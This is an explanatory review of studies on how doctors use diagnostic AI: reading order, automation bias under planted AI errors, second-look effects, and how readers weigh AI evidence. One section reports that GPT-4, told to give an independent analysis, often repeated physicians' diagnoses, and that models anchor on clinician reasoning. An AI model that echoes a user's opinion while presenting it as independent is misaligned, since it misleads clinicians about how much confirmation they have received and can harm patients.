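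Without heat maps, order made no real difference to the knee results. Seeing the AI first was better than answering first only on the scans with heat maps, where radiologists who had answered first did slightly worse than without the AI. Cabitza and colleagues think the explanations made the AI more persuasive whether or not it was right, but that doesn't explain why the same maps did no harm when radiologists saw them from the start.

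Each combination of order and heat map used 60 scans, and unless the researchers rotated the scans among the combinations, one set may have been harder, which could explain part of the results. Radiologists who answered first changed their minds in only about one case in 20. For those changes to produce the figures in the table, nearly every change without a heat map would have to be right and most changes with one would have to be wrong, which seems no more likely than unequal difficulty.

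The ECG result is much larger, and surprisingly good. The AI was right on 14 of the 20 tracings. Doctors in training who saw its diagnosis first scored 83%, or between 16 and 17 correct. Even if they accepted all 14 correct diagnoses, they must also have corrected two or three of the six wrong ones, or about 43%. Their colleagues working unaided got 45% of all the tracings right. So the trainees would have had to accept every correct suggestion and be almost unaffected by the wrong ones. That could happen if the AI's errors fell on easy tracings, or if the group that saw the AI first was more skilled. The study can't rule out the second possibility, because that group never gave unaided answers.

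Cabitza and colleagues suggest that people who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's defend their own, whereas people who see the AI's answer first examine it critically. The researchers still recommend having doctors answer first when a hospital introduces AI, and again at regular intervals, so that the hospital can see how the AI is changing their judgement.

### The effect of looking twice

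Studies that record a reader's answer before and after revealing the AI's result have another weakness. The reader examines the case twice, and a second look can catch mistakes even without the AI's help. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers alone and 88 after seeing the AI's marks. If looking again without the AI would have raised the total to 83, the AI is responsible for five of the extra cancers and the second look for three. The study measures only the combined gain of eight and cannot separate the two effects, because every reader who looked again also had the AI's result.

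In one part of an experiment with 227 radiologists, 35 read 50 chest X-ray cases without AI and then reviewed the same cases with it. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), which reanalyses the data, warns that this comparison "combines AI access with repeat exposure". Many older studies of chest images use the same design, including 20 of the 38 in the review by Li and colleagues. The safety-net effect adds to the overestimate of AI's benefit by lowering the unaided score.

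Researchers can avoid the problem by having a control group look twice without AI, or by comparing different people who are each seeing a case for the first time. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which one group of doctors diagnosed lung tissue first with AI and then without it, while the other group did the reverse. Over the whole trial, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.31 times as high with AI. In the first period, before the groups switched, they were 2.48 times as high, so the benefit cannot have come from doctors seeing cases again.

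The second look also complicates comparisons of reading order, because radiologist-first reading gives the radiologist two looks at each image and concurrent reading gives one. If radiologist-first reading is more accurate, the reason may be the additional look rather than the independence of the first opinion. The reason may not matter to a department choosing between the two orders, since it would get the benefit of the second look anyway. But it does matter when a department is deciding whether to pay for the AI, because asking radiologists to check their own reports might achieve some of the same improvement.

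Readers in the veterinary experiment changed only 70 answers after taking a second look and seeing the AI's advice, so neither can have had much effect. In the ultrasound study, the second look should have helped readers more in the session where the AI came second, but they improved less in that session.

### Written cases and language models

The largest recent randomised trial of reading order used written case histories, not images. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians up to six cases each. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. The researchers instructed the AI, a version of the large language model GPT-4, to analyse the case and then write a comparison of its analysis and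 the physician's.

The researchers assigned 27 physicians to see the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical databases, and then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians' own answers, before AI | 75% |
| AI shown second | 82% |
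| AI shown first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI first. The researchers planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). The two groups listed the evidence almost equally well. The score for actionable decisions was one of several secondary measures, and the researchers describe the trial as exploratory.

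The physicians who saw the AI second scored 75% on their first answers. Their rise to 82% therefore includes the effect of looking again. Comparing 85% with 75% avoids that problem because both scores are for first answers, from different physicians. It could still exaggerate the AI's benefit if physicians tried less hard on a first answer they knew they could revise. Everett and colleagues note that physicians without AI had a median score of 74% in an earlier trial with the same cases, which suggests that the physicians who saw the AI second made a normal effort on their first answers.

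### When the AI has already seen the answer

GPT-4 was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it often repeated them. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each group. GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when it had received only the case, and in 48% when the same message included the physician's answers. For next steps, the figure rose from 24% to 52%.

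A language model bases each word on all the text it has received, so an instruction to ignore part of that text does not remove it. Developers also train these models on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. As a result, the AI anchors on the physician's first opinion, giving it too much weight. A physician who finds the same diagnosis in the AI's "independent" analysis may feel confirmed, although the AI has partly repeated what the physician told it.

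This may explain some of the difference on actionable decisions. Physicians who answered first received a less independent second opinion than those who saw the AI first, so changing the order also changed the advice. Even so, the physicians' actionable scores rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in only 12.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a clinician's reasoning affects AI diagnosis, using 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight language models. They ran each case without a clinician's opinion, with an expert's reasoning that included the correct diagnosis, and with misleading reasoning that left it out. On average, the expert reasoning made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to list the correct diagnosis, though some of that gain came from simply copying the expert's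 answer, and the misleading reasoning made them 5.4 points less likely.

Misleading reasoning lowered accuracy by 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, but had almost no effect on Gemini 3 Pro. In the GPT-5 family, versions that reasoned more before answering were harder to mislead. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored much of the lost accuracy in the three models the researchers tried it on.

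The image classifiers in the veterinary study worked only from the X-ray, so a radiologist's provisional read could not affect their output. It could affect software that also takes in text. A system that completes the radiologist's sentences, for instance, works from the beginning of the report, and its suggestions may support whatever the radiologist has started to say. When the radiologist reads first, the two opinions are independent only if the software produces its own before receiving the radiologist's.

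### Why the results differ

None of these experiments found that people were significantly more accurate when they answered before seeing the AI's result. In the image studies that measured agreement, readers agreed with each other more when they saw the AI's result early. Fleiss' kappa among the veterinary radiologists was 0.55 when they saw it immediately and 0.49 when they read the image first. The three ultrasound radiologists also ranked the lumps more similarly when they saw the AI's category from the start.

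The effect of order on accuracy varied across studies. Seeing the AI first made almost no difference in the veterinary study or on knee scans without heat maps, but added 14 to 20 points on ECGs. Results also differed on whether people follow the AI more when they see it first. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, gave physicians written descriptions of 82 rare hormonal disorders. Five junior specialists made their own diagnosis and then reviewed the AI's. Three other junior specialists and three doctors in training had the AI's output from the start. Accuracy was similar, at 48% to 56% for the first five and 45% to 62% for the others. But the results of the five who answered first were closer to the AI's, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 for the others.

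This is the reverse of what happened with the dog X-rays. The groups differed in their members and amount of training, and with only five and six physicians, a few individuals could produce the pattern. Differences in confidence may also explain the reversal. Unaided, junior specialists named the right disorder first in only 35% of these cases, so they had good reason to doubt their answers. After seeing the AI's diagnosis, they corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors. The veterinary radiologists were doing familiar work and may have seen little reason to change their minds. If so, people stick to their first opinion mainly when they are already sure of it.

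The quality of the AI matters too, because an order that makes people follow the AI more should generally help when the AI is better than they are and harm them when it is worse. In the ultrasound study, the AI was much better than the radiologists, and the order that gave it more influence produced better diagnoses. The simulated AI for knee scans was about as accurate as the radiologists, and without heat maps the order made no difference. The ECG specialists don't fit this pattern, because they gained 14 points from seeing the AI first even though it was only slightly better than they were. None of these experiments used an AI that was clearly worse than its readers, which is when having the human read first should help most.

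## What readers do when the AI is wrong

An AI that usually helps radiologists can still mislead them on the cases it gets wrong. To measure this, researchers have to look at those cases separately, and they often add AI errors on purpose so that there are enough to count.

If reading first protects radiologists from these mistakes, those who record an opinion before seeing the AI result should abandon fewer correct answers than those who see it with the image. How many of their own errors they correct matters just as much.

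### Planted errors in mammograms

In an experiment published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne and his colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inside Precision Medicine reports that the radiologists had to assign each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, which doctors use to decide what to do next. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

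Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for almost 80% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was correct and for less than 20% when it was wrong. For radiologists with more than 15 years' experience on average, the figures were 82% and 45.5%. Dratsch had expected wrong advice to influence the less experienced radiologists, but was surprised that it also affected the most experienced.

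The drop from 80% to 20% is the difference between reading with correct suggestions and reading with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how much wrong suggestions lowered accuracy compared with no AI. If the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. If they would have been right 75% of the time, correct suggestions raised it by 5 points and wrong ones lowered it by 55.

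The results also depend on how often the AI is wrong. The researchers simulated the AI and made 30% of its suggestions in the main set wrong, far more than a hospital should accept in daily use. At that rate, inexperienced radiologists would be right about 62% of the time (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20). If they reacted the same way to a tool that was wrong on 5% of mammograms, they would be right about 77% of the time. But radiologists who rarely see errors may check for them less carefully, so their accuracy on that 5% could be worse than in the experiment.

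All the radiologists could see the AI's suggestion when they chose a category, so the experiment shows how badly concurrent reading can go wrong, but not whether recording their own opinion first would have helped.

### False alarms on brain scans

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) compares wrong advice with no advice. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. Nine readers in Munich examined 20 magnetic resonance scans of the brain's arteries twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI tool and once without it. On ten of the scans, the tool had marked at least one harmless structure, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm. The researchers had shown the readers five correctly marked scans to build their trust in the tool, and told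 them to look at its marks before the original images.

The readers rated each section of artery from 1 (aneurysm certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present). The table shows how they rated the ten false marks. Each group had three readers, so each group gave 30 ratings.

| | Rated "certainly absent": without AI | With AI | Follow-up MR scans recommended: without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
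| Residents, up to a year in neuroradiology | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Qualified radiologists | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Qualified neuroradiologists | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

Only the changes among the residents were statistically significant. Across all readers, most of the increases in suspicion involved arteries that the same person had rated "certainly absent" without the AI, so the false marks influenced confident readings as well as doubtful ones.

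The same tool also helped the residents, who found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although that difference could be due to chance. The false alarms led them to recommend more MR scans but no more catheter examinations, which are invasive. A hospital might accept the extra scans, since missing an aneurysm can be fatal.

Possible legal consequences, rather than misplaced trust, may explain some of the extra follow-up. Two radiologists said these would make them feel compelled to follow up anything the AI had marked, even if they doubted it. A provisional read would not remove that pressure, since the AI's mark stays on file whichever opinion came first.

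Kim and colleagues designed their study around false alarms and did not test how readers respond when the AI misses something. Many of the readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the tool to miss very little, and they showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook. They could therefore be more vulnerable when the AI misses an aneurysm than they were to the false marks in the study.

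### What training changes

The residents in Munich were far easier to mislead than the neuroradiologists, but each group had only three people, so individual differences could account for part of the gap. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison. In it, 20 residents read descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Every case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Each resident saw one version of each case, chosen at random. Because the same case came with good advice for some residents and bad advice for others, differences in difficulty between the cases cannot explain the results.

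| Correct next step recommended | Good estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Junior residents, all cases | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Senior residents, all cases | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Junior residents, cancers only | 92.0% | 48.0% |
| Senior residents, cancers only | 88.0% | 96.0% |

The senior residents had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in the AI's estimates was 5 when the estimates were good and 1 when they were wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for the juniors. The seniors were not more suspicious of AI in general, and their training seems to have helped them recognise wrong estimates.

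The seniors were almost unaffected, which is hard to reconcile with the drop to 45.5% among Dratsch's most experienced radiologists. The task may explain the difference. A written case already lists the suspicious features, so a doctor who knows what they mean has good reason to reject a low risk estimate. On a mammogram, the radiologist first has to decide whether the feature is there. The invented estimates were also very far off, and a suggestion that is wrong by one BI-RADS category is much harder to dismiss.

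Understanding how AI works may not substitute for skill in reading the images. Sánchez cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled even physicians who had been trained in AI.

### Estimates against the clock

Readers in a hurry might rely on the AI more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 28 pathology experts, who examine tissue for signs of disease. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then estimated again two weeks later with an AI's figure on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds for half of the images. The second round is closer to concurrent reading than to radiologist-first reading, because the experts made new estimates with the AI's figure in view instead of revising their earlier ones.

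One method of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that line. In 67 of the 560 estimates with AI, the experts switched to the AI's side of the line. They abandoned a correct answer in 38 of these cases and corrected a wrong one in 29. Yet the average error fell with AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

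Experts made 19 harmful switches with the time limit and 19 without it. But after a harmful switch, their estimates were an average of 27.8 points from the truth with the limit, compared with 19.4 without it.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how strongly the AI's figure pulled on the experts' estimates. Leaving out a constant, their model is roughly

estimate with AI = 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI's figure.

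An expert who correctly estimated 20% and then saw an AI figure of 40% would end up at about 29%, which is on the wrong side of the decision threshold even though the expert never accepted the AI's answer. Anchoring can therefore reverse a decision without anyone noticing that they have deferred to the AI. Participants gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.48 with the time limit, up from 0.41 without it. More experienced participants relied on the AI's figure less.

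The weight of 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. The AI's figure and the expert's second estimate both partly follow the true percentage, so they would resemble each other even if the expert had never seen the AI's figure. People's estimates also vary slightly from one fortnight to the next, so some would cross the 25% line by chance.

### Changing an answer already given

In two studies, participants saw the AI's answer either with their own in front of them or moments after giving it. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recruited 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Each received three X-ray examinations of arms or hands from a pool of 21. They said whether they saw an abnormality, then viewed the AI's heat map, then its yes-or-no diagnosis, and could change their answer at each stage. The AI had performed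 well in the laboratory, but it was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations.

| Accuracy | Own answer | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 65.2% |
| Qualified radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% |

These are net changes, but because the question has only two possible answers, they also roughly show how many answers people switched. When the AI was wrong, anyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one. The students' share of correct answers fell from 59.0% to 49.4% in these cases, so they lost about 16% of their correct answers (9.6 out of 59.0). When the AI was right, they corrected about 23% of their wrong answers (13.0 out of 55.7). By the same arithmetic, the qualified radiographers lost about 6% of their correct answers and corrected about 30%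 of their wrong ones.

Both groups followed the AI more readily when it was right, and the qualified radiographers were better at telling when it was right or wrong. The figures are uncertain, though. Participants gave their first answers on single images and their final ones on whole examinations, so seeing the other views could have produced some of the gains and hidden some of the losses. Many of them used a phone, and their unaided accuracy of about 50% is no better than guessing. Across all participants, the improvement when the AI was right is statistically significant, but the loss when it was wrong could be due to chance.

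In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten Romanian residents with 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging each assigned BI-RADS categories to 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later they saw the images again, with the AI's results and their own earlier answers, and decided whether to change those answers. They changed 216 of 2,230. Of these changes, 131 moved the answer closer to the category two experts had agreed on, 80 moved it further away, and 5 did neither.

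The residents improved mainly where it mattered most, on the breasts that the experts found suspicious enough to consider a biopsy (category 4 or 5). They put 72.0% of these breasts in those categories before seeing the AI and 82.3% afterwards. Their agreement with the experts on the other breasts hardly changed. But no group took a second look without AI, and the residents had four more weeks of training by the time of their second look, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the AI.

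The AI also influenced the residents when it marked nothing. In the 79 such cases where they changed the category, they lowered it in 67. When the AI reported high suspicion and they changed the category, they raised it in 63 of 66 cases. The results do not separate the AI's mistakes from its correct answers, so they cannot show how many of the 80 harmful changes its mistakes caused. The residents' own explanations give some indication. They attributed 79 of the 216 changes to a finding they had overlooked and 70 to trusting the AI over their own judgement, and gave other or unclear reasons for the rest. A second opinion is meant to prompt another look at an overlooked spot, but trusting the AI without better evidence is automation bias, even when the resulting category is right.

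The residents were much more likely to change answers they had been unsure of. They changed the category for 3.6% of the answers they had been completely confident in, and for about a quarter of those with the two lowest confidence ratings. In another 325 readings they kept the category but changed their confidence, usually upwards, and in 271 of these they said the reason was trust in the AI. If the AI makes the same mistake as the resident, it can therefore do harm without changing the report, because the resident becomes surer of the wrong answer and is probably less likely to ask for help.

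### Checking another reader's work

People may also go along with a wrong first opinion when it comes from a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) compared how radiologists check an AI with how they check each other. Either a commercial AI or one of five radiologists read each mammogram first and drew boxes around anything suspicious. One of four other radiologists then saw the image with the boxes and made the final decision, and could accept the boxes, dismiss them or add new ones. In a random half of the cases, the researchers told the second reader who had gone first, and in the rest they concealed it.

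The mammograms came from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four second readers each assessed both breasts of every woman, for a total of 1,760 decisions. The figures below pool the published counts for cases the AI read first and cases a radiologist read first.

| First reader's result | Cases | Second reader reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
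| Found a cancer | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Correctly found nothing | 998 | 55 (6%) |

Second readers corrected nearly half of the errors and changed about 5% of the correct results to wrong ones. They corrected a smaller share of the missed cancers than of the false alarms, probably because missed cancers, unlike false alarms, had no box drawing attention to them. In routine screening, two radiologists reading independently would each have had a chance to find the 52 missed cancers.

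Second readers were more critical of the AI than of their colleagues, which is the opposite of what automation bias would predict. After accounting for how accurate the first reading was, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had gone first. Telling second readers that the first reader was an AI raised the share of cases they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

The second readers may have been good at spotting the AI's errors partly because these were easier to spot, whoever they thought had made them. The AI raised many more false alarms than the radiologists did, and many were for calcium deposits that radiologists learn to recognise as harmless. The second readers dismissed 63% of its false alarms over large benign calcifications, but only 21% of those over benign masses. They had also read a summary of the software's usual errors and practised on ten cases.

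Their scepticism also led second readers to dismiss 13 correctly marked cancers, all of them found by the AI rather than a colleague. They knew the first reader was the AI in seven of these cases but not in the other six, so prejudice against the AI is not enough to explain the dismissals. People may learn to discount all of an AI's marks when many of them are false alarms.

Final decisions were less accurate overall when the AI went first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), because the second readers could not remove enough of the AI's false alarms. The experiment used many more cancers than a screening programme would see, and no earlier mammograms. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Hera-MI, the company that makes the software. The second readers always saw the first opinion from the start, so the study can show that they did not follow the AI blindly, but not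 what they would have done after making a provisional read of their own.

### Two years of working with the same AI

Experiments that last a few hours cannot show how people's habits change once they get used to a tool. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) used the records of an American hospital system that in August 2019 began introducing an AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. They collected 117,063 CT scans of patients with a suspected clot from 2012 to 2024, including 62,915 taken after the AI was introduced.

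When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the work list and displayed an orange alert. Although this is nominally AI sorting, the typical radiologist received 99.7% of alerts after opening the scan. The AI's opinion therefore came somewhere between concurrent and second reading, and no one recorded a provisional read.

In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

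The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists learned when to trust the AI, or that they stopped checking. Suppose that 85 of every 100 alerts are correct. A radiologist who rejects 30 of them must be dismissing at least 15 real clots. If the radiologist sees what happens to those patients and learns from it, rejections should drop towards 15, and patients benefit. If the radiologist instead tires of disagreeing and accepts whatever the AI reports, rejections also drop, but the radiologist accepts false alarms too, and some patients take blood-thinning drugs they don't need. The rejection rate looks much the same in both cases, so researchers would need to know which alerts were correct to tell them apart. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured agreement, not accuracy. They also suggest that radiologists may accept more alerts to avoid liability for a missed clot.

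Other figures from the hospitals do not settle the question. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.1% of scans before the AI and 10.3% after, and death rates hardly changed. But the AI flagged only about 11% of scans, so accepting 18 more of every 100 alerts would add only about two diagnoses per 100 scans. The monthly diagnosis rate already varied between 7% and 14%, so a change of that size could easily go unnoticed. The hospitals also introduced the AI at different times over three years, so the second-year figure comes from a slightly different group of radiologists than the first-year figure.

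Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's reported clots, while others rejected almost none. Radiologists who opened the AI's key image for about a quarter of alerts agreed with the AI most often, in 91% of cases. Those who rarely opened it and those who opened it for nearly half of alerts both agreed in 81%. The researchers suggest that the rare users were ignoring the AI and the frequent users were checking it closely, in which case a radiologist's rate of disagreement doesn't show how carefully they checked the AI's findings.

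Years since medical school made no clear difference to how often radiologists agreed with the AI's positive results. Agreement ranged from 80.6% among the most experienced quarter to 87.2% among those with 6 to 10 years, a gap that could be due to chance. This need not contradict the experiments in which beginners were easier to mislead. The radiologists who signed these reports were further along in their careers than the Munich residents. The agreement rate also counts a beginner who wrongly accepts a false alarm the same as an expert who rightly accepts a real clot.

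Provisional reads would have shown whether radiologists were finding more of the flagged clots on their own or only accepting more alerts afterwards.

### How far a provisional read protects

Of the experiments described so far, only the one with X-rays of dogs gives accuracy under wrong advice for both reading orders, and its four-point advantage for reading the image before seeing the advice could be due to chance. Separate studies suggest a larger difference, but they tested different kinds of readers. Accuracy fell by about 60 points among Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists when they saw wrong suggestions with the mammogram, and by about 5 points overall among the students and radiographers who answered first.

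That comparison is weak evidence. The 60 points include whatever the correct suggestions had added, whereas the 5 points are measured from people's unaided answers. Participants also had different reasons to trust the AI. Dratsch's radiologists began with ten correct suggestions in a row, while Rainey's participants worked with a system that was wrong almost half the time, and their trust in it fell from about 4 out of 5 to just over 3 over three examinations. People who have watched a system fail will probably resist its suggestions whether they see them before or after reading the image themselves.

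The studies also count errors differently. The pathology experts abandoned 38 correct answers, or 7% of all their estimates, but that total includes the many estimates for which the AI was right and could not mislead them. If the AI was on the wrong side of the cutoff for a quarter of the estimates, the experts abandoned a correct answer in about 27% of those cases. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

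One difference between the studies fits the idea that recording an opinion helps people keep it. When the Munich readers saw false marks, they became suspicious mostly of arteries they had confidently cleared in their other session, without the marks. They made these judgments without their earlier ratings in front of them. The Romanian residents had their earlier answers and seldom changed the ones they had been sure of. However, the Munich study looked only at false marks, while the Romanian study looked at all of the AI's results, many of which would have agreed with the resident.

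If readers stick to a provisional read because they are confident in it, reading before the AI may protect trainees the least, even though they are more likely to be misled by wrong advice. An experienced radiologist who is sure of a correct answer will usually keep it, but would probably have recognised many of the AI's errors anyway. A trainee is more often unsure, and an unsure reader will easily change a provisional read, whether the AI's advice is right or wrong.

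## Whether readers can combine the AI's opinion with their own

A radiologist who has both their own opinion and the AI's on an X-ray has to combine them into one diagnosis. If radiologists weigh the two opinions badly, they will often get the wrong answer whichever came first. In the working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested how well radiologists do this. One of the four researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, argues for giving radiologists and AI separate roles.

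### Four conditions and three designs

The experiment used 227 professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read images remotely, and 324 chest X-rays from Stanford's hospitals. For each X-ray, the radiologists gave the probability of each possible abnormality and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with the AI's predictions, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a neural network called CheXpert, estimated the probability of each condition from the image alone.

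The main results cover two broad categories, cloudy areas in the lungs (airspace opacity) and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it. Five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital provided the reference answers. A condition counted as present if their average probability for it was above 50%.

The researchers used three designs because each has a different weakness. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 X-rays, 15 under each of the four conditions, and never saw the same one twice. This measures the AI's average effect, but not how a radiologist's opinion of a particular X-ray changes. In the second, 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 X-rays under all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart, but they might have remembered an AI prediction from an earlier session. In the third, 35 radiologists judged 50 X-rays without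 AI and then all 50 again with it. This prevents remembered predictions from affecting the readings without AI, but can't separate the AI's effect from that of a second look.

Agarwal and colleagues report "no evidence of order effects on diagnostic quality", meaning the order of the conditions and sessions. The AI's effect was similar when they counted only the first condition each radiologist worked under, and when they adjusted for how many X-rays the radiologist had already read. In the second design, seeing the AI's predictions in one session did not shift the radiologists' answers towards those predictions in the next. The radiologists did get faster with practice, by about 80 seconds per X-ray between the first session and the last.

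The experiment did not directly compare seeing the AI first with reading the image first. In the first two designs, whenever radiologists had the AI's predictions, they saw them together with the X-ray, as in concurrent reading. The third design is closer to radiologist-first reading, but radiologists saw the predictions only after reading the whole set, and no comparison group in that design saw them from the start. The AI's effect on diagnostic quality was almost identical in the first and third designs. That suggests order matters little, but the two groups were different people, and only one looked at the X-rays twice.

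### Better information, no better answers

The AI's area under the ROC curve was 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists'. The researchers calculated that the best possible combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's unaided opinion would reach 0.88. A hospital could calculate this only if it recorded the radiologist's opinion before showing the AI result.

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their answers moved about 18% closer to the AI's but did not get more accurate. With the X-ray alone, the radiologists' probabilities were an average of 22.6 percentage points from the reference answers. Adding the AI's predictions increased this error by 0.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding clinical history reduced it by 0.9 points, so the radiologists could benefit from some kinds of extra information. Reading with AI also took about 4% longer.

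The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent (a probability below 20%), but less accurate when it gave a middling probability. In those uncertain cases, they also made more wrong decisions about follow-up. Uncertain predictions would not make radiologists less accurate on average if they combined the evidence correctly, because they could give such predictions little or no weight.

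Agarwal and colleagues also found that the AI helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident that a condition was absent. This result is less secure, because a radiologist who gives a healthy patient a probability of 2% has little room to improve and will probably give a slightly worse answer next time, with or without AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, show that this regression to the mean can create false patterns in the same data. Grouping cases by the AI's confidence avoids the problem, because the AI's prediction for an X-ray never changes.

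### A formula for weighing two opinions

The researchers described the radiologists' reasoning with a formula based on odds. A probability of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The strength of the AI's evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common that AI result is among patients with the condition as among patients without it. To update the odds correctly, the reader multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each piece of evidence can have its own weight:

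log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI signal) + *d* × log-odds from the reader's own view

If *p* is the reader's own probability, *q* the probability after seeing the AI, and *L* the likelihood ratio, this becomes

log(*q* / (1 − *q*)) = *b* × log *L* + *d* × log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

In the correct answer, *b* = *d* = 1, as long as *L* includes only what the AI's result adds to what the reader already knows.

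A reader can give the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own view, so that *b* is smaller than *d*, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. A reader can also mistakenly treat overlapping evidence as independent. The radiologist and the AI look at the same image, and if both react to the same shadow, the AI's opinion partly repeats the radiologist's. A reader who ignores this uses the wrong *L* and counts the shadow twice.

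The paper uses "automation bias" to mean that *b* is larger than *d*. The usual sense is broader and includes failing to check the evidence. The researchers estimated each radiologist's own view from a reading without AI, and their formula has no separate term for searching the image less carefully once the AI's predictions are on the screen. Radiologists with a *b* below *d* can still follow wrong advice, as they did in the experiments with planted errors.

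### One reader, one AI result, several right answers

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of a condition, and the AI's result has a likelihood ratio of 4. In the experiment, where about 15% of patients had each condition, an accurate AI prediction of roughly 41% would be evidence of this strength. If the reader treats the AI's result as independent of their own evidence and gives it full weight, the odds rise from 0.43 to 1.71, a probability of 63%. If *b* is 0.3 and *d* is 1, the ratio of 4 counts as only about 1.5 (4 to the power of 0.3), and the probability rises to 39%.

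The right answer depends on why the reader said 30%. If the reason was a cough and fever in the patient's notes, which the AI was not given, the AI's result is mostly new information and the right answer is close to 63%. If the reason was a shadow on the X-ray, the AI has probably reacted to the same shadow. Its result might then multiply the odds by only 1.5, and the right answer would be 39%.

| What the AI's result really adds | Right answer | Reader who gives full weight | Reader with *b* = 0.3 |
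|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of 4 (all new) | 63% | 63% | 39% |
| Ratio of 1.5 (mostly overlap) | 39% | 63% | 39% |
| Ratio of 1 (nothing new) | 30% | 63% | 39% |
| Ratio of 0.7 (evidence against) | 23% | 63% | 39% |

In the second row, the reader with *b* = 0.3 counts the shadow twice but also gives the AI's evidence too little weight, and the two errors cancel out. In the first row there is no overlap, so the low weight leaves the reader's answer much too low. In the last two rows the answer is too high, even with such a small weight on the AI.

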